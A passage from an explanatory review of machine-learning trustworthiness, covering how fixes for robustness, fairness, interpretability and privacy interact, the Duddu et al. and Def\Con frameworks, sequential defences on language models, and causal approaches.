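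Li and colleagues did not measure robustness or interpretability. Their models are also far smaller than those companies now sell, and they used only general preference data, while developers of commercial models often add safety data. Li and colleagues expect larger models to behave similarly, but their experiment can't confirm that. The experiment is useful here mainly because researchers could repeat its design with all three properties.

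### No agreed score for interpretability

Of the studies above, only the one by Singh and colleagues scored interpretability. Ren and colleagues left out transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks. Some broader frameworks have the same gap. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of workshops on trustworthy language processing, describes two of the best-known sets of tests. DecodingTrust covers toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, ethics, fairness and two kinds of robustness, but not interpretability, while TrustLLM's framework includes transparency. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* lists explainability among the dimensions that earlier work proposed, but evaluates four others.

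*TRUSTVIS* (2025) criticises the field for examining properties of models mostly in isolation, though its own framework covers only safety and robustness. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* cites a review that found robustness, fairness and privacy to be the three dominant concerns, so a study that measured those three would still leave out interpretability.

Fairness has conflicting definitions too, but anyone can calculate each one from a model's decisions and a few facts about the people concerned. Robustness depends on which changes one makes to the input, but measuring it then only requires counting correct answers. Interpretability also depends on how someone explains the model and who reads the explanation, so a programmer may follow a decision tree that a loan officer can't.

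The faithfulness score that Singh and colleagues used is a useful measure of how well LIME describes a model. Logistic regression was likely to do best on it, because LIME's linear approximations suit it. But a logistic regression with 500 features could get a perfect score and still be too complicated for a person to follow, while a short decision tree that anyone could read might score badly because its output changes in sudden steps.

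Other measures don't apply to every model. Shah and colleagues and Srinivas and colleagues both tested gradients, but a decision tree has no useful gradients, and neither method transfers easily to text. The two methods can also give different results for very robust networks, whose gradients did well in Shah and colleagues' test but worse in Srinivas and colleagues'. Whether a study finds that robustness and interpretability keep rising together may therefore depend on which measure it uses.

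Tests with people come closer to the purpose of interpretability, but they are expensive, and their results depend on the task and the participants. Adebayo and colleagues needed 200 people to compare a few explanations of a dog classifier. Repeating this for more than 500 models would take over 100,000 participants.

A language model's written reasoning is faithful if the model really used it to reach its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some studies find larger models more faithful and others find them less so, and it calls for standard tests. It also describes a conflict between faithfulness and robustness. To test faithfulness, a researcher can insert a mistake into the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If the model still answers correctly, it was probably not relying on that reasoning,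 so it counts as less faithful. But a robustness test would count the same correct answer as a success. On this test, a model that ignores more of the inserted mistakes is by definition more robust and less interpretable.

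## What does fixing one problem do to the others, and can the fixes be combined?

Making a model fairer may also make it easier to attack, as Singh and colleagues found after reweighing training data. Predicting such side effects would save a lot of testing, and Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2024) propose a way to do so in *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*. They use "defence" for any technique that reduces a risk, including adversarial training, fairness training and explanations. They conjecture that side effects have a common cause, which is that a defence changes, or depends on, how much the model overfits or memorises its training data. Shortcut learning is another proposed common cause.

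### Overfitting and memorisation

A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data. The generalisation error measures the difference in average loss $\ell$:

$$\mathcal G_{\text{err}}=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim \text{test}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]-\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim \text{training}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

In practice, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan use the gap between a model's accuracy on its training examples and its accuracy on new ones. A model that is right for 99% of its training examples and 91% of new ones has a gap of 8 percentage points.

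Memorisation concerns a single example $z_i=(x_i,y_i)$. If $\mathcal A$ is the training procedure and $S$ the training set, then

$$\text{mem}(\mathcal A,S,i)=\Pr_{f\leftarrow\mathcal A(S)}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]-\Pr_{f\leftarrow\mathcal A(S\setminus z_i)}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

Suppose a lender trains 100 models on data that include an unusual borrower, and 98 of them correctly predict whether that borrower repays. It trains another 100 without the borrower's record, and only 30 get it right. The memorisation score is the difference between the two success rates, 0.68. For a typical borrower it would be close to zero, because the models could learn the right answer from similar borrowers.

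Two factors influence overfitting: the size of the training set and the model's capacity. Capacity also influences memorisation, as do six other factors:

- the length of the data's "tail", meaning how many classes have few examples
- the number of input features
- the priority the model gives to stable features, which keep predicting the label when the data change
- the smoothness of the loss
- the distance of training examples from the decision boundary
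- how easily someone can tell datasets, groups of people or models apart from the model's outputs

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan then collected evidence on how each factor relates to each defence and each risk. The table shows some of their results. A plus means the factor tends to rise with the defence's effectiveness or with the risk, and a minus means the opposite.

| Factor | Adversarial training | Fairness training | Explanations | Risk: attack | Risk: unequal treatment |
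|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training set | + | | | | |
| Length of tail | − | | | + | + |
| Number of features | | | − | | |
| Priority of stable features | + | + | | | |
| Smoothness of loss | + | | | − | |
| Telling training data from other data | + | | + | | |
| Telling groups apart | | − | + | | + |
| Distance from boundary | + | − | | − | |
| Capacity | + | | | | |

To predict how a defence will affect another risk, a developer looks for a factor linked to both. The defence should increase the risk if both correlate with the factor in the same direction, and reduce it if they correlate in opposite directions. When several shared factors lead to conflicting predictions, the developer has to judge which factor has the strongest effect.

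### Two predictions, one of them wrong

Fairness training should make a model easier to attack because it reduces the distance between examples and the decision boundary. The proposed mechanism is that the model memorises some members of a minority in order to treat the group equally, which brings the boundary closer to them. An attacker then needs a smaller change to push an example across it. This agrees with earlier research that the survey cites, and with Singh and colleagues' result.

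The guideline fails for the effect of adversarial training on fairness. The only factor the two share is the length of the tail of the data distribution, and its sign differs between them, so under the guideline adversarial training should make a model fairer. The studies in the survey found that it instead widened the gaps between classes. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan acknowledge that their guideline doesn't cover this case, because the tail describes rare classes, whose members need not belong to a minority group.

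A long tail makes adversarial training less effective and unequal treatment worse, but it can't explain how adversarial training affects unequal treatment, because the training doesn't change the length of the tail. A method can cause a side effect through a factor only by changing that factor, as fairness training changes the distance from the boundary. A long tail also can't explain Xu and colleagues' results for cats, since the classes in that study were equally large. Overfitting looks like a poor explanation too, because the survey reports that the two factors that influence it, training set size and model capacity, didn't affect the disparity.

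### Two new interactions

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan listed 14 interactions that nobody had studied and tested two for which they already had code. Both concern privacy.

Researchers predicted that fairness training would make it harder to reconstruct a person's record from a model's output, because the outputs would differ less between groups. They trained a network to predict income from ten features in census records, while a second network tried to infer race and sex from its predictions. Training the first network to defeat the second made it much fairer but reduced its accuracy from 84.4% to 78.0%. As predicted, the error in reconstructing records rose, from 0.85 to 0.95. The researchers also correctly predicted that this benefit would disappear with more features. With 20 features, the error was 0.93 for both the ordinary and the fair model.

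The other prediction was that explanations would reveal facts about the training data as a whole. An attacker saw only attribution scores and had to tell whether women made up 50% of the training data or some other share. The attacks beat the 50% accuracy expected from guessing for most shares and with all three attribution methods. When the alternative was 10% women, accuracy with integrated gradients rose from 48% for the smallest network to 70% for the largest, which supports the idea that capacity matters. The evidence on the number of features is less consistent, since accuracy fell from 81% with 15 features to 50% with 35, but the attack on the largest network reached 70% with all 42.

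These predictions succeeded, but there are only two, and neither tests a link between robustness, fairness and interpretability. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan say that their framework establishes correlation, not causation. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for measuring such side effects, notes that the factors still lack a comprehensive evaluation.

### A rule for combining defences

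Even if a developer knows the side effects of each defence, two defences may interfere with each other. The simplest rule is to apply them at different stages: one to the data before training, one during training, and one to the finished model. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, found that this rule often fails because it ignores what the defences do. They propose a replacement called Def\Con, which needs no experiments:

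1. Check whether both defences act at the same stage. If so, go to step 2, otherwise to step 3.
2. Predict a conflict if the later defence changes the whole model or dataset, since it may overwrite the earlier one. Otherwise predict that they are compatible.
3. Check whether the earlier defence relies on a weakness in the model. If not, predict that they are compatible.
4. Predict a conflict if the later defence removes that weakness. Otherwise predict that they are compatible.

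Watermarking shows why step 3 is necessary. To be able to prove that they own a model, a developer can train it to give a secret answer whenever a picture contains a white patch. This watermark relies on the same weakness as a backdoor attack, so a backdoor defence applied later will probably erase it.

Duddu and colleagues compared the two rules by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that a rule identifies correctly. On eight pairs from earlier work, Def\Con scored 90% and the stage rule 40%. This was not an independent test, because they had used earlier work to design Def\Con. They then tested 30 new pairs on pictures of clothes and faces, and counted a pair as conflicting if, on at least one dataset, either defence worked less well than it did alone. Def\Con scored 81% and the stage rule 36%. Adjusting the settings of the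 conflicting pairs resolved one conflict that Def\Con had missed, which raised its score to 86%.

Def\Con is clearly the better rule, but we can learn little from these scores about how robustness, fairness and interpretability interact. The five conflicts it correctly predicted among the new pairs all involved watermarks. Only two pairs combined two of those three properties: adversarial training with explanations, and fairness training with explanations. Duddu and colleagues counted both as compatible, which isn't surprising, because explaining a finished model doesn't change it. The quality of the explanations can still change. With adversarial training, their error fell from 0.59 to 0.15 for faces but rose from 0.12 to 0.22 for clothes.

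Duddu and colleagues did not test the most relevant pair, adversarial training and fairness training. Both act during training and change the whole model, so Def\Con predicts a conflict. The experiments excluded all ten pairs of this kind because combining the two defences requires modifying a defence or using a non-standard training sequence.

### Why order matters

Reweighting differs because it happens before training and doesn't rely on a weakness, so Def\Con predicts that a developer can reweight the data and then use adversarial training. Duddu and colleagues expect fairness preprocessing to avoid conflicts if it comes first, but they could not test this because the method they tried was ineffective on their images.

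Adversarial training may undo an earlier fairness fix. Suppose a lender reweights its data and trains a model with an income threshold of $30,000, which approves 60 of 100 applicants in each of two groups. Adversarial training on the same weighted data then moves the threshold to $31,000. If 5 applicants in group A and 20 in group B have incomes between the two thresholds, the model now approves 55% of group A and 40% of group B. The weights made the outcome independent of the group in the data, but this did not ensure equal approval rates after the threshold moved.

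Reversing the order creates a different problem. If the lender starts with a robust model and retrains it in the ordinary way on reweighted data, nothing in the second round of training rewards resistance to attack, so the model may lose it. Another possibility is to give each example its weight $w_i$ inside the adversarial objective:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i w_i\,\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)$$

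This approach addresses both goals at once, but its weights come from the original data rather than from the robust model's errors. Fair-Robust-Learning instead updates its weights from measured errors.

The closest experimental evidence comes from language models. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, applied pairs of defences one after the other to six open models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used two methods each for fairness, privacy and safety, which here means refusing harmful requests. If $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are a model's risk scores at the start, after the first defence and after the second, the share of the first gain that the second defence reverses is

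$$\frac{S_2-S_1}{S_0-S_1}$$

For example, if debiasing lowers a bias score from 0.30 to 0.10 and a safety defence then raises it to 0.22, the defence has reversed 60% of the gain. A developer who compared only the first and last scores would still see an improvement. The table covers three kinds of sequence, each with two debiasing methods on six models.

| First defence | Second defence | Sequences in which the first gain shrank | Largest share reversed |
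|---|---|---|---|
| Debiasing | Adversarial training | 12 of 12 | 72% |
| Debiasing | Preference training | 5 of 12 | 40% |
| Adversarial training | Debiasing | 6 of 12 | 42% |

Adversarial training reversed at least 19% of the fairness gain in every case. Preference training had the same safety goal but often left the gain intact or increased it, so the damage depends on the method as well as the goal. The debiasing methods altered the model rather than reweighting the data, so these results are only indirect evidence about reweighting.

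In 57 of the 144 sequences Meng and colleagues tested, the second defence reduced the risk it targeted but increased the risk the first defence targeted. These included 30 of the 48 sequences that began with fairness. All six methods change the whole model after its original training. If that counts as a single stage, Def\Con would predict a conflict every time, which is far too pessimistic. Meng and colleagues ran each sequence only once, so some small changes in either direction may be due to chance.

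They also looked for a cause inside the models. In some of the conflicts, the second defence pushed activations back along a direction in which the first had usefully moved them. Penalising this reversal during the second round of training preserved more of the first defence's gain in six selected cases, and the second defence still reduced the risk it targeted. The use of activation directions comes from interpretability research, which here helped to combine two other kinds of fix.

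### Can causal models reconcile the goals?

*Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) argues that many trade-offs arise because models learn correlations without regard to causes. A developer could use a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to their effects, to keep the legitimate paths to the outcome and block the others. The model should then be more robust, because causal relationships tend to hold when the data change. It should also be fairer, because it no longer uses the blocked paths, and easier to explain in terms of causes.

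Binkyte and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, in which models were more likely to classify Black defendants as high-risk. A causal model might show that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods distorts the predictions, and they say that adjusting for this can make the predictions both fairer and more accurate. But if the labels record arrests rather than crimes, a corrected model could predict crimes better and still score worse on the test data, so the claimed gain in accuracy would be hard to verify.

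The methods they describe need different amounts of causal knowledge.

| Method | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|
| Causally constrained learning | An explicit or partly explicit causal graph |
| Invariant feature learning | Data from several environments, but no graph |
| Disentangled representations | Weaker assumptions, ideally with causal constraints or data from interventions |
| Double machine learning | The cause of interest and data on other variables that affect both it and the outcome |
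| Causal discovery | Assumptions under which data can reveal the graph |

Binkyte and colleagues argue almost entirely from other people's work. They report no experiments, and they describe the use of causality to reconcile several goals as largely unexplored. The evidence on invariant feature learning is also discouraging, since invariant risk minimization (IRM) did not consistently beat ordinary training in careful comparisons. To test whether causality can reconcile these goals, researchers would have to train a causal model and a good conventional one on the same data, then compare their accuracy, robustness, fairness and interpretability.

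One objection is that developers rarely know the causal graph, and data alone may not determine it. If income and postcode are correlated, income may determine where people live, or the neighbourhood may affect what they earn. Both graphs can fit the same records, but they imply different treatments of postcode. Binkyte and colleagues accept that graphs drawn by experts can be subjective and that methods for discovering graphs are sensitive to noise. They reply that some methods work with a partial graph, and that combining causal discovery with language models is promising. A partial graph is enough for some questions, but a graph proposed by a language model still needs checking because it may repeat errors in the literature.

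Even with a correct graph, some conflicts would remain, such as the one between equalized odds and calibration when groups repay at different rates. Binkyte and colleagues also concede that people may consider it unfair to use a real cause, such as the factory closure that led to one postcode's missed repayments, and a graph can't determine whether it is.

### What to measure again

Since no rule yet predicts side effects reliably, developers have to test for them. The table lists the checks that matter most after each type of fix, based on the side effects researchers have observed.

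| Fix | What to measure again | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Accuracy for every class and group, with and without attacks; any earlier fairness gain | Hard classes can fall further behind, and debiasing can partly reverse |
| Reweighting or fairness training | Resistance to attack in each group; fairness criteria that were not the target | The boundary may move closer to some people |
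| Removing a shortcut | Accuracy on ordinary and shifted data, by group; attributions | The model may switch to another shortcut |
| Editing activations | General ability; bias with realistic prompts | The edit can damage other skills or remove only part of the bias |
| Preference training | Bias, truthfulness and privacy | All three got worse in Li and colleagues' experiment |
| Adding explanations to a finished model | Fidelity in each group; what the explanations reveal about the training data | The model's decisions stay the same, but the explanations can mislead or leak information |

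A developer who applies several fixes should run these tests after each one, using the same test data. Testing only at the end can hide a reversal, as in the example where the bias score fell from 0.30 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.22. It also helps to repeat the training with several random seeds, as D'Amour and colleagues did.
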